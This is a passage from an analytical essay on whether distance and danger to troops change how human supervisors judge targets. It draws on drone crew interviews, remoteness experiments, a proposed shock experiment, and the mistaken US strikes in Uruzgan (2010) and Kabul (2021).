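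Air-defence crews still work inside the target area. In June 2025, US commanders expected Iran to attack Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar and moved most of their forces off the base. 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’* reports that about 44 soldiers stayed to defend it with two Patriot batteries. In The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History*, General Dan Caine describes the tactical director as a lieutenant aged 25 or 26, sitting in a vehicle beside the early-warning operator. Any missile the lieutenant wrongly let through might have hit that vehicle.

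In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg also shot down a US Navy F/A-18, after Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the cruiser's strike group. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the volley came earlier than the crew expected and put them under more stress. It also describes many other problems, some of them systemic, so, as in 2003, it is hard to say how much danger to the crew contributed to the error.

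### Whether distance gives more time

A remote supervisor can wait without risking their own life, and in the Tornado case waiting would probably have prevented the mistake. But if someone in Nevada had controlled the battery in Kuwait, a real missile would have arrived just as soon, and waiting would have risked the lives of the soldiers beside the radar. A remote supervisor has more time only when nobody else is in immediate danger either, as when a drone crew watches a house for weeks.

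The extra time also has to bring new evidence. Waiting while the screen shows the same wrong symbol doesn't help anyone tell a missile from an aircraft. The Tornado's path was about to change, so a few more seconds would have given the computer better evidence and raised sensitivity, in the signal detection theory sense.

After shooting down the Tornado, the US Army tried to create time for a second look. Hawley writes that commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. The F/A-18 was shot down under this arrangement after the tactical director unintentionally ended the pause.

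A supervisor may also have nothing to do nearly all of the time. An American general asked Hawley's organisation how to keep Patriot operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone watching an on-the-loop weapon from another continent would have the same problem. They might be less likely to panic, but boredom could make them slow to veto.

### What a supervisor can't see from far away

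*Making Decisions From a Distance* (Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, 2015) introduces an experiment on medical decisions by observing that people who interact through technology lack context about the person they are deciding about. A drone's camera can also remove context. If it zooms in far enough to show what a man on a rooftop has on his shoulder, it may leave out the builders on the next roof who are waiting for a pipe. If it zooms out to include them, the object may be only a few pixels wide.

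Cameras miss some context. The head of the French squadron told Jeangène Vilmer that talking to local people about family, marriage, children and cooking helped his crews understand what they saw on screen and spot suspicious behaviour. Crews in Nevada can't easily have these conversations. Being nearer made the French crews less safe, but if he is right, it also made them better at distinguishing fighters from civilians.

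The French also put four people in one cockpit: the pilot, a sensor operator, an intelligence officer and an image interpreter. In the American system these people work in three different places, sometimes on different continents. The squadron head thought the French crew members' biases partly cancelled out, because someone could always remind a colleague that the people on the screen were women and children. This is one commander's view of his own crews, and four people who hear the same wrong briefing could easily agree on the same mistake, as the Patriot operators did. The benefit he described comes from sitting together, so an air force could also have it with crews based at home.

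Drone crews often know more about the person they are watching than soldiers know about an enemy. Jeangène Vilmer points out that crews may follow someone for weeks and learn his habits, whereas a soldier who looks an enemy in the eye usually knows nothing about his life. This helps when the crew already knows whom it is watching and has time to watch him. The supervisor with six seconds to veto an attack on the man on the rooftop has the camera's narrow view without the weeks of observation.

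Distance might also make it easier to refuse an order to attack. Sparrow suggests commanders will be careful about what they order when the drone's link records everything, and that loyalty to comrades puts less pressure on a drone crew than on a squad of marines. He gives no measurements of either effect, and thinks refusing an order can still badly damage a career.

### Reluctance to kill

People may find it easier to kill from a distance, which would make a supervisor more likely to fire even without fear. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* described a 2017 test of this by the psychologist Abraham Rutchick and colleagues. They asked 317 students to try out a machine that appeared to grind up ladybugs but didn't. Each student was given ten ladybugs and told to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and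 watched and heard it over a video link.

The students in the same room killed fewer than the remote students. The researchers told half of the remote students that the machine was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country, and found no significant difference between the two groups. If the same is true of weapons, the effect comes from working through a screen, and how far away the operator is hardly matters. A gunner who uses a screen to fire from inside an armoured vehicle might then be as detached as a crew in Nevada while still in danger.

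The replication was less clear. Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, repeated the experiment with 205 students who believed the ladybugs were dying. Students beside the machine killed an average of 4.37 ladybugs beyond the required two, and remote students killed 4.96. The difference was in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect about twice as large, so they could have missed a small one.

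The remote students did feel less bad about the task, averaging 5.06 on a nine-point scale of negative emotion, compared with 5.91 for the others. The original experiment had found the reverse pattern, a significant difference in killing but not in emotion. Katz and colleagues argue that remoteness reduces negative feelings, which in turn leads to more killing. Students who felt less bad did kill more, but they rated their feelings afterwards, so some may have played down their discomfort because they had killed so many.

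No student was ever in danger in these experiments, so differences in safety can't explain the results. But the experiments measured willingness to kill, not the ability to choose the right target, because every target was a ladybug and sparing one harmed nobody. A supervisor who finds killing easier might approve more attacks on people carrying pipes, but might also hesitate less over people carrying launchers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that students who think they are testing a machine on insects are a very weak guide to what soldiers will do to people.

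Jeangène Vilmer rejects the idea that killing gets easier with distance. His counterexamples include the Rwandan genocide, in which the main weapon was the machete, and the massacre at Haditha, where US marines shot 24 unarmed Iraqis at close range. These cases show that being close to victims often fails to stop people from killing them, but they don't rule out an effect of distance, because the same killers might have killed even more readily through a screen. His better argument is that drone crews watch people for a long time and then have to count the dead, which pilots of fast jets rarely do. The remote students could see and hear the machine, but only for as long as it took to kill a few insects.

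### Assuming that strangers are enemies

A supervisor who is safe also makes assumptions about the people on screen. Danielson, Conway and Vonasch (2024), in *What I don't know can hurt you*, asked members of the public whether a US pilot should fire on a farmhouse in Iraq. The farmhouse held a man who made chemical weapons for Islamic State and a second person, whose description varied. Among 464 Americans in 2016, 24% endorsed the strike when the second person was an innocent farmer, 58.5% when nobody knew who he was, and 78% when he was another fighter.

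A repeat in 2020 put the last figure at 49%. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) gives headline figures of 53% for an unidentified bystander and fewer than one in four for a known civilian.

Danielson and colleagues' explanation is that people assume strangers in a war zone are enemies. When they asked 93 Americans directly, 61% thought the second person belonged to Islamic State. Respondents put the chance at 58% on average, with those who endorsed the strike at 71% and those who opposed it at 46%. However, some people may have decided in favor of the strike first and then raised their estimate to match.

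The assumption that the stranger is an enemy seems fairly weak and may not be universal. In a later experiment, only about half of the Americans thought the stranger was an enemy, and the result was much the same for a war between two fictional countries. In a British sample, 37% thought so and 32.5% endorsed the strike, not significantly more than when the person was a known civilian. It may also be reasonable to suspect someone who is in a farmhouse with a maker of chemical weapons.

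Beliefs about the stranger also can't explain all of the support for the strike. In another version, participants read an exact probability that the stranger belonged to Islamic State. Even when the probability was zero, 30% endorsed the strike. They were apparently willing to kill a civilian to get the other man, and better information about the civilian wouldn't have changed their minds.

Nobody in these experiments was in danger, and there was no endangered group for comparison, so the results don't show that safety makes people more willing to kill. The participants also weren't trained to make such decisions. Danielson and colleagues think training could make people either more or less willing to strike, and they found some evidence that people with ties to the military endorsed the strike on the unidentified person more often.

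The bystander in the farmhouse was not the pilot's target, so his death would not be a false alarm in the sense used for the man on the rooftop. But the same assumption could affect both decisions. A supervisor who already believes that most unknown men in a war zone are fighters needs to see less on the screen before letting the weapon fire. Being safe removes one reason to fire early but doesn't correct that belief, so even a calm supervisor can have a liberal criterion.

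## Responsibility for troops under fire

Danger to the soldiers in the street may affect a distant supervisor the way danger to themselves affects people in a simulator, whether through fear or through the consequences of a miss. If so, putting the supervisor at a distance changes who might die but does not improve the supervisor's decisions.

Concern for the soldiers could also make a supervisor more careful, because a missile that lands in the wrong place can kill them too. Studies therefore need to show not just that people far from a battle care about the troops in it, but whether caring makes them require more evidence before firing, less, or the same amount.

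### Interviews with crews who had killed

Joseph Campo (2015), a US Air Force officer who had flown Predator and Reaper drones, interviewed 111 pilots and sensor operators who had killed people with them. A sensor operator controls the camera and guides the missile once the pilot has fired it. Campo asked each person about their first strike and any other that had affected them. He compared first strikes with three kinds of mission that he expected to be stressful.

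| Kind of event | Any emotional response | Negative emotional response |
|---|---|---|
| First strike | 71.6% | 27.9% |
| Friendly troops in danger | 89.5% | 52.6% |
| Near or actual collateral damage | 77.8% | 66.7% |
| Near or actual unintended casualties | 81.8% | 72.7% |

Missions with friendly troops in danger had the highest rate of emotional response in the study, at 89.5%, but the difference from the comparison rate of 71.6% could easily be due to chance. The difference in negative responses was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Campo wrote that crews were 3.0 times more likely to respond negatively when troops were in danger, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in rates when an outcome is common. The rate of negative responses was slightly less than twice as high.

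Campo withheld the number of events for security reasons. All four percentages he gives for missions with troops in danger would fit 19 events, of which 17 produced an emotional response and 10 a negative one. If there were 19 events, two fewer negative responses would have lowered the rate from 52.6% to 42.1%.

Memory probably inflated these figures as well. Campo asked everyone about their first strike, but to keep the interviews short he didn't ask how they had felt about every later one. Later strikes were therefore more likely to enter the data if they had upset or pleased someone. One pilot said nearly all of his 11 drone strikes had supported troops in a firefight or under direct threat, and he reported no strong reaction to any of them. A count of every such strike by every crew member would probably give a rate well below 89.5%.

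The table also shows that negative responses were most common among crews after unintended casualties or near misses, so a crew member who remembers such an event has a reason to hold fire. This doesn't mean that crews minded civilian deaths more than soldiers' deaths, because some of the missions with troops in danger ended well, whereas every event in the bottom two rows went wrong or nearly did.

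Campo's closer look at the missions with troops in danger suggests that the distress came mostly from actual losses. Six people described strong negative reactions. In five cases, a friendly soldier was killed or wounded during the mission. In the sixth, the crew's own missile malfunctioned and nearly hit the troops it was meant to protect.

Four pilots said they had felt euphoric for more than a day after a successful strike. Campo writes that their happiness came from completing the mission and removing a threat to troops, not from killing. One of them found it gratifying to have "a direct effect in saving lives". Another crew member said striking earns "street cred" in the squadron. A pilot who correctly decides that a man is holding a pipe rather than a weapon may get no such reward, although one of Campo's interviewees said some of his best days were when he helped troops without having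 to fire.

Crews reported no comparable attachment to the people they targeted. Several had tracked a target for a long time before killing him, and all of them denied forming a personal connection. They might have been reluctant to admit such a connection to a fellow officer. But if their denials are true, a crew can follow a man for weeks and learn his habits without coming to care about him, yet care a great deal about the soldiers he threatens after a few minutes on the radio with them.

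### Two missions

One of Campo's case studies concerns a sensor operator under 25. His crew joined a battle with little notice. Troops were taking fire from a line of trees and already had two casualties. Their air controller, the person on the ground who requests and directs air strikes, wanted a missile immediately so that helicopters could collect the wounded. The operator recalled that it felt like a training run, with no time to think, and that he and the pilot hardly spoke. They fired, the shooting stopped, and the controller estimated that they had killed ten enemy fighters.

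The operator's distress came afterwards. He shook, had what he called "kind of a panic attack", and hid from his colleagues in a dark room. On the way home he had to pull over because he couldn't drive. He put this down to both having killed people and having got the troops back to their base.

In another case, an experienced pilot was searching for a sniper who had troops pinned down. Nobody knew where the sniper was, so a helicopter was firing into an empty field to make him keep his head down. While the pilot searched, the sniper killed a soldier. The pilot had never met or spoken to the soldier and had seen him only as a few pixels on a screen, but he broke down when he told Campo about it two years later. He had not fired a shot on that mission and felt he had been no help.

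The pilot's experience resembles what a supervisor might feel after a miss, although he hadn't held fire on someone he could see. People who have watched a soldier die in this way may be quicker to approve the next attack. They may also conclude that firing at the wrong place helps nobody. Campo did not ask the pilot how the death affected his later decisions.

The sensor operator's case also suggests how danger can influence a crew that is not itself afraid. According to Campo, when drones support ground troops, the pilot usually talks only to the air controller, who relays the strike request and gives the final clearance. The pilot can refuse to fire. The controller may be under fire, and so face self-threat in the full sense. If that makes the controller too ready to call someone hostile, a crew in Nevada that trusts the controller will make the same mistake, just as an operator who approves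 every nomination adopts the machine's criterion.

### Emotions and decisions

Distance does not seem to keep crews calm. All but three of Campo's 111 interviewees recalled physical signs of nerves around their first use of a weapon, such as a racing heart, sweating, shaking or difficulty speaking. One person's hand shook so badly that it was hard to push the buttons in the cockpit. Another said that adrenaline started to flow whenever ground forces requested a strike. A supervisor who is safe may have no defensive action to hold back, but won't necessarily be calm when making decisions.

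Nearly everyone had these nerves, whatever the mission, so they can't show that danger to troops has the same effect as danger to oneself. People might tremble because they are about to kill for the first time, or because they fear making a mistake.

Campo's one finding about decisions is that twenty-two people, more than a third of those he asked, said they had delayed or refused a strike because something "did not feel right". All of them believed they had prevented unintended casualties or damage. This is evidence that remote crews do sometimes exercise a veto, but nobody checked whether they were right, and any of these decisions could have been a miss. Campo also doesn't report how many of them came while troops were under fire, so those cases can't be compared with the rest. If crews rarely refused requests from troops in danger but often refused others, either concern for the troops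 or lack of time could explain the difference.

Eight people were also uncomfortable with killing at all, and four had opted out of a mission to avoid it, two of them without telling their superiors. An unwilling crew member might require a great deal of evidence, or might arrange to be absent and leave the decision to someone more willing.

Campo acknowledges several other limits. The interviewees were volunteers recalling feelings that were sometimes years old, although they had been able to replay the video of their strikes. He also had little access to people who had left the service after a severe reaction. An Air Force psychologist estimated that in one command, fewer than ten people in four years had stopped flying drones because of psychological trauma from combat duties, so their absence probably made little difference to the averages.

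Even without these problems, the interviews would show only how people felt, not whether their misses and false alarms changed when troops were in danger.

### Whether safety can be more stressful than fighting

Some people who know this work think danger to others can be worse than danger to oneself. Campo cites Ben Shalit's book *The Psychology of Conflict and Combat* (1988), which reports that experienced Israeli officers were more afraid of letting others down than of dying. Shalit also claimed that responsibility could make controllers who direct aircraft from a safe place feel more stress than they would in the battle. Campo thought this helped explain his own results, but he did not claim that drone crews feel more stress than the soldiers they support, and his study had no soldiers to compare them with.

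Others have reached similar views through experience. Blair and House, a Predator pilot and a counsellor to drone crews, wrote that watching someone you care about go through something is very different from going through it yourself. Peter Lee wrote in The Psychologist that he had once assumed drone crews must be detached from killing. After interviewing 45 serving and 21 former crew members, he concluded that they were acutely aware of what their actions meant. These accounts are evidence against Arkin's worry about numbed killing, at least for crews who watch the results on video. They offer little evidence about whether a crew that is acutely aware of the soldiers will fire too soon.

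Surveys by the US Air Force School of Aerospace Medicine seem to show the opposite. Campo describes one, begun in 2010, in which Wayne Chappelle and colleagues compared 670 people who worked with Predator and Reaper drones to 751 airmen in non-combat jobs. Clinical distress was more common in the drone group (20% compared with 11%), as was post-traumatic stress disorder (5% compared with 2%). But the most common sources of stress were long hours, shift work, badly designed control stations, the need to stay vigilant, and fighting a war while living at home.

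A second survey, published in April 2011, covered 600 people who worked with armed drones. None of them put combat among their main sources of stress, even though the researchers' definition of combat stress included protecting ground troops. If Shalit is right that responsibility for others can be more stressful than fighting, you might expect at least some of these people to have mentioned it.

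Campo objected that the surveys included many people who had never killed anyone. In three of the squadrons he visited, between 42% and 64% of pilots had fired a weapon in combat. The first two surveys also included intelligence staff, who don't fire weapons, as well as aircrew. A third survey covered 426 people, all aircrew, and still found that most of their stress came from working conditions.

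The surveys and the interviews can both be right because they measured different things. Shift work affects a crew every week, whereas a firefight with troops in danger may last a few minutes and happen a few times a year. A crew member asked what wears them out may reasonably say night shifts, even if those few minutes were the most frightening of their career. Chappelle did not conclude that crews were indifferent. He told Live Science's *Drone Wars* that their own lives weren't at risk but that "the reality of what they're doing is really clear to them".

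A supervisor's criterion depends on those few minutes, so the surveys are weak evidence against an effect of danger to troops. They may be better evidence about sensitivity, because exhausted people may be worse at telling a launcher from a pipe. In the third survey, 26% of crews on active duty were emotionally exhausted.

*Drone Personnel* (2017) describes a study by Otto and Webber of 709 US drone pilots. About one in 12 received a mental-health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011, and their rates of diagnosis did not differ significantly from those of pilots of crewed aircraft. Being out of danger evidently doesn't protect drone pilots from psychological problems, but their shifts could be the cause as easily as responsibility for troops.

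### An experiment on helping

If danger to others produced the same brain activity as danger to oneself, that would support the idea that the first can substitute for the second. Vieira and Olsson (2022), in *Neural defensive circuits underlie helping under threat in humans*, come close to testing this. They put 49 volunteers in a brain scanner and showed them what seemed to be live video of another person about to receive one or two electric shocks. The volunteers had less than two seconds to decide whether to help. If they didn't help, the other person was always shocked and they never were. If they helped, there was about a 70% chance that both would be shocked.

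Several brain regions that other researchers have linked to quick escape from danger were more active before people chose to help. These included the insula, deep in the side of the brain, and the part of the midbrain that became active when police recruits waited for a dangerous opponent to draw. This difference appeared only when people decided early in the trial, well before the shock was due. People also helped more often if activity in their insula and amygdala, a region involved in fear, closely matched how threatened they felt. Whether that activity matched how distressed the other person looked made no detectable difference.

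Vieira and Olsson conclude that the brain's defences against danger may help people to protect others. Their experiment does not show that a safe supervisor's brain will respond to soldiers in danger as a soldier's own brain does. The volunteers who helped accepted a large risk of being shocked themselves, which is enough to explain activity in regions that deal with self-defence. The experiment never put only the other person at risk, whereas the supervisor in the rooftop case can protect the soldiers without being in any danger.

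Even the link between this activity and helping is uncertain. Because people seldom refused to help, the main analysis grouped refusals with harmless trials, in which no shock was coming. Some of the extra activity before helping could therefore have come from the threat of a shock rather than from the decision to help. A second analysis left out the harmless trials but included only the 28 people who had refused often enough. When two shocks were coming, it again found more activity before people helped in the insula, but not in the midbrain. Vieira and Olsson had also told people to balance how often they helped and refused, so the participants' choices were not entirely free.

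An earlier experiment with 98 people found that they helped more often when the shock was about to happen. This would suggest that urgent danger to someone else makes people readier to act, but the 2022 experiment didn't find this effect. Helping also couldn't hurt a bystander in that experiment, whereas a supervisor helps the soldiers by letting a weapon fire at a man who may only be holding a pipe.

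### The missing experiment

No published shoot/don't-shoot experiment seems to have put only a third party at risk. In the experiments with plastic bullets and shocks, either the shooter was in danger or nobody was. A fairly simple change to the shock-belt experiments would directly test whether a threat to others affects shooting decisions.

Participants would decide whether to shoot figures on a screen who hold either a pistol or something harmless. After an error, the shock would go to the participant, a teammate in another room, both or neither, depending on the condition. The teammate should be watching and visible on video in all four conditions, because being watched might change people's decisions by itself. An actor could play the teammate and pretend to be shocked, as in Vieira and Olsson's experiment.

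| Who gets a shock after an error | Criterion if only self-threat matters | Criterion if threat to others has the same effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Baseline | Baseline |
| Participant | More liberal | More liberal |
| Teammate | Baseline | More liberal |
| Both | More liberal | More liberal, perhaps by a larger amount |

A miss and a false alarm should bring the same shock, and half the figures should be armed, so that participants have no reason to favour one error over the other. In the model with a d′ of 2, a criterion of 1.0, halfway between the centres of the two curves, leads to the fewest shocks. A participant who uses it makes about 32 errors in 200 decisions. One who becomes as liberal as the supervisor with a criterion of 0.52 makes 37, so the teammate gets more shocks. If participants set a criterion below 1.0 when only the teammate was at risk, a calm wish to spare the teammate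 wouldn't explain it, and fear for the teammate would be a better explanation.

The time limit should be fixed and generous, perhaps two seconds, so that people gain nothing by shooting early. The experiment also needs many more decisions than the 15 per session the soldiers made in the camouflage experiment. With 100 harmless figures per condition and a false-alarm rate of about 14%, chance would typically make one person's rate differ by about 5 percentage points between two conditions. Averaged over 50 people, this difference falls to about 0.7 points, so a real rise of 4 points should be detectable unless people vary widely in how they respond to threat.

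Equal penalties would help to isolate fear, but they don't match the situation in the street, where a man with a pipe doesn't hurt anyone if the supervisor leaves him alone. A second version could therefore give shocks only after misses, to the participant in one condition and to the teammate in another. A calm participant who wants to avoid shocks should now shoot more readily in both. Comparing the two shifts would show how much weight people give to a teammate's pain relative to their own. The size of either shift alone would be less informative, because a shock to an actor is a poor substitute for the death of a soldier.

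A further variation could test the air controller's influence by having the teammate request shots over the radio in a calm voice on some trials and a frightened one on others, while the figures on the screen and the penalties stayed the same. If participants shot more harmless figures when the voice was frightened, moving the supervisor to another continent would not remove the problem as long as the radio link stayed open.

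## Force protection and the record of mistaken strikes

Force protection is the military term for measures, including attacks, meant to keep one's own troops from harm. Two mistaken American strikes in Afghanistan, in Uruzgan province in 2010 and in Kabul in 2021, began as force protection. Investigators later recorded what distant crews and analysts had seen, said and believed. Most of these people thought they were protecting someone on the ground, but it is harder to tell whether this belief led them to mistake civilians for fighters.

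### How danger to troops reaches a distant crew

A drone crew learns about danger to troops mainly from the air controller, who passes on what the ground commander considers a threat. The crew can't see much of what worries the commander, such as intercepted enemy messages, so it has to rely on his judgment of how serious the danger is.

A threat to troops can also change the rules for using force. After investigating civilian deaths in a 2009 battle, U.S. Central Command (2009) did not recommend cutting back air support, especially for troops under fire. But where there was no direct or imminent threat, it wanted commanders to make avoiding civilian casualties their first priority. In effect, this allows a more liberal criterion for firing when troops are in danger, whether or not anyone is afraid.

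A threat can sound more urgent as people relay it. In Uruzgan, the ground commander asked for an "AirTIC", a precaution that brings aircraft closer in case a fight starts. A "TIC", short for "troops in contact", means troops are already exchanging fire. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which reconstructs the strike from the investigation's records, found that the helicopter crews received the request as a TIC. One pilot thought a 12-man team was "about to get rolled" and wanted to help.

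Crews may also feel personally responsible, as some of Campo's interviewees did. A crewed gunship had watched over the team in Uruzgan until it ran short of fuel. Its commander knew leaving would put the troops in greater danger, and told the air controller to stay safe. The pilot of the remaining Predator drone, who was in Nevada, told his crew, "so it's us".

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At three in the morning, a US special forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio messages suggested that the Taliban were gathering to attack them. A gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village. When it left at 5:34, a Predator drone crew took over watching them. Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, saw the same video and sent the crew typed messages, but couldn't talk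 to the air controller directly.

*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official transcript of the crew's conversations. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) uses it to show how the crew came to describe the vehicles in terms that made them suitable targets. The crew called three vehicles travelling together a "convoy" and a change of direction "flanking" (moving round to attack from the side). When the passengers got out to pray at dawn, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban.

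Information that pointed the other way often reached the controller late, in a weaker form or not at all.

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the controller |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two | A possible rifle and two "possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helping a child into a vehicle | Possible use of human shields, after the crew thought it saw a scuffle |
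| 7:10 onwards | Vehicles leaving the area, too far from the troops to be flanking them | Nothing about this assessment |
| After 7:30 | 21 men of military age and two possible children, later changed to one adolescent | The same figures, with the crew's own estimate of "early teens" |

The crew had disputed the first reports of children. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. When the controller heard about the adolescent, he replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

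The vehicles had turned west at about 6:50, after two fighter jets flew over. At 7:08 the pilot told the controller that the crew couldn't yet say whether the vehicles were flanking or leaving. The screeners decided soon afterwards that they were leaving, but the crew did not pass this on, and the pilot kept looking for roads that would take the vehicles back to Khod.

The ground commander had other reasons to expect an attack. His information included intercepted messages telling fighters to gather, reports of women and children leaving nearby villages, and intelligence that the group to the north planned to join another. He thought the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. An operations centre in Kandahar had measured the straight-line distance as 12.8 km. At 10 miles an hour, a speed the vehicles had rarely exceeded earlier that morning, covering that distance would take 48 minutes,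 and one helicopter pilot estimated that the actual journey would take about three hours.

At 8:46, two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles on the commander's authority. According to one of the investigators, the vehicles were about 5.5 km from the troops when first seen and 15 km away when hit. Holder gives the second distance as 21 km. Village elders named 23 dead, and the US military identified 15 or 16. The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted. They were travelling together for safety, and nobody found any weapons.

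### What went wrong in Uruzgan

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, faulted the Predator crew and the command posts more than the ground commander. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) credits the commander with "tactical patience" for waiting several hours, but lists among the failings that he didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The crew had ignored or played down information that the vehicles might not be an attacking force, and McHale called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*, 2010). Four officers received reprimands.

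The best evidence that force protection influenced the crew is the pilot's explanation. He told investigators that treating the vehicles as possibly flanking was "the most conservative call", by which he meant keeping the troops safe. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had taken "conservative" to mean holding fire. Both men wanted to err on the side of caution, but this meant a strict criterion for the investigator and a liberal one for the pilot. When Arkin wrote that robots could act conservatively, he meant it in the investigator's sense.

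However, the pilot was explaining himself after a disaster, when protecting troops was the most respectable motive he could offer. During the flight, the crew also made remarks that had little to do with anyone's safety. One of them said a truck would make "a beautiful target". As the vehicles crossed a river, the pilot said he hoped the passengers would drown. An analyst in Florida told investigators that the crew's desire to attack interfered with its assessments.

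Even if the crew had not been concerned for troops, its expectations could have led it to many of the same mistakes. It assumed that men travelling at night in that area were Taliban, so it took a glimpse of a possible rifle as evidence of this. When no weapons were visible, the pilot guessed that the men had hidden them under their clothes. If a crew treats both seeing a weapon and not seeing one as signs of hostility, more video can't help it tell fighters from civilians.

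Others who were as safe as the crew reached different conclusions. The screeners knew about the team at Khod and thought the vehicles were driving away from it. A military lawyer at the operations centre in Kandahar watched the same video and saw no hostile act or intent. But a colonel at Bagram, who was also far from the vehicles, wanted to strike before they could "get on top of our guys". He believed the vehicles were getting closer, and he hadn't looked at a map.

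A threat to others evidently doesn't make everyone see an attack. The crew may have been more affected by the threat because they had been talking to the controller for hours and the screeners hadn't talked to him at all. But the screeners also had a different job, identifying what was in the video, and the lawyer became involved only at about eight o'clock. One strike can't show which of these differences mattered.

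Teamwork also failed in a way unrelated to how anyone interpreted the video. The officers in Kandahar decided that helicopters should force the vehicles to stop so that soldiers could search them, but the ground commander never heard about the plan. He said he had sent a message that he was about to attack, while an officer at the centre insisted that they would have stopped him if they had received it. Investigators couldn't check his claim because their transcripts of his messages ended at 6:50.

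The commander who authorised the Uruzgan strike was in Khod, so he was in danger if the vehicles really were coming for him. The case therefore can't show whether someone who was safe would have authorised the strike, but it does show that distant observers may fail to correct someone in danger and may even make the error worse. The commander's warnings gave the crew a reason to look for an attack, and the crew's reports then gave him more reason to expect one.

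### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, a bomb at a gate of Kabul airport killed 13 US service members and at least 160 Afghan civilians, according to U.S. Central Command (2022). US troops at the airport were still evacuating people. Intelligence reports warned that the local branch of Islamic State would attack again, using a white Toyota Corolla and a motorcycle.

Three days after the bombing, drones spotted a white Corolla on its way to a building that the US military associated with the group. *Above the law* (Krebs, 2023) describes the next eight hours from 66 partly redacted pages of the military's investigation. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an aid organisation. Analysts saw him make many stops and thought he was driving evasively. He and others loaded water containers, which the analysts took for explosives because the men handled them carefully. A motorcycle appeared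 nearby, as the intelligence had predicted. When Ahmadi parked in a courtyard and someone shut the gate behind him, analysts thought he had reached where the attackers would prepare.

The missile hit at 4:53 p.m., killing Ahmadi and nine others. Seven of the ten dead were children. The car had no connection with Islamic State. According to The Intercept (2021), Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general who reviewed the strike, found that the drones had followed a different Corolla from the one in the intelligence.

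The evidence of concern for others is more direct here than in Uruzgan. One analyst told investigators that "the risk of failure to prevent an imminent attack weighed heavily". That remark is ambiguous, because the analyst may have dreaded the deaths a failure would cause, the blame, or both. Another analyst had felt confident that the strike had saved countless lives. In remarks published by CNN (2021), General Kenneth McKenzie, who was in charge of US forces in the region, said those behind the strike had acted in the "earnest belief" that they were preventing an imminent threat to US forces and evacuees. They were therefore trying to protect civilians as well as troops.

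The threat also limited how long analysts could check what they had seen. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that Said concluded US forces genuinely believed they had to hit the car before it got closer to the airport. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that he also concluded the short timeline had made it hard to do the careful analysis that might have caught the error. McKenzie had denied that the strike was rushed. Eight hours is much longer than the six seconds in the rooftop example, but it is still a short time to find out who a stranger is.

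Time pressure doesn't explain everything. Krebs found that after a commander had approved the strike, a new intelligence report arrived saying the target would delay the attack until the next day. If the analysts believed the report, they would have thought the troops were no longer in immediate danger. Krebs writes that the analysts set it aside because they did not want to lose sight of the car. They may have been trying to protect the troops from an attack the next day, or they may have been too committed to the strike to stop. It's hard to attribute their decision to a fear that the car was about to explode at the airport.

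Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that the commander of the strike cell, who decided to strike, was on the ground in Kabul. Depending on where in the city he was, a car bomb at the airport might have killed him too. As in Uruzgan, a drone was involved, but the person who made the decision was not clearly safe.

### Expectation without fear

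Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said blamed the Kabul strike on confirmation bias, limited communication and a heightened threat. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Either this bias or a wrong starting belief can cause a mistaken strike even if nobody is afraid.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that analysts see four signs, such as frequent stops and heavy bags, each twice as likely if the driver is a bomber. If the signs are independent, together they multiply the odds that he is a bomber by 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The final odds still depend heavily on what the analysts believed at the start.

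| Chance of a bomber before the signs | Chance after reading the signs correctly | Chance after treating each sign as five times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 38% |
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 99% |

The middle column assumes analysts have no bias. An analyst who starts with a 1 in 10 chance should still end up far more suspicious than one who starts with 1 in 1,000. The mistake in Kabul may have started with too high an initial estimate, because white Corollas were common and the description fitted many innocent drivers. The last column adds confirmation bias, with analysts seeing each bag as a probable bomb because they already suspect the driver.

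Danger to troops and the expectation of an attack are hard to separate in Kabul because the same bombing increased both. It made another attack seem more likely, showed what could happen if one was not stopped, and may also have frightened people. All three would favour a strike. Even a completely calm analyst with the same intelligence would have been readier to approve a strike on 29 August than a week earlier.

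The analysts also had a limited view. Trees and an overhang hid parts of the courtyard, and the quality of the video made it hard to see civilians. One analyst noticed movement from the house but had no time to react. Said found that evidence of a child was visible two minutes before the strike. McKenzie, quoted by the U.S. Department of Defense, said the military struck at that moment because the car was stationary and because it wanted to reduce the risk to civilians. The military apparently cared about civilians but didn't know any were there.

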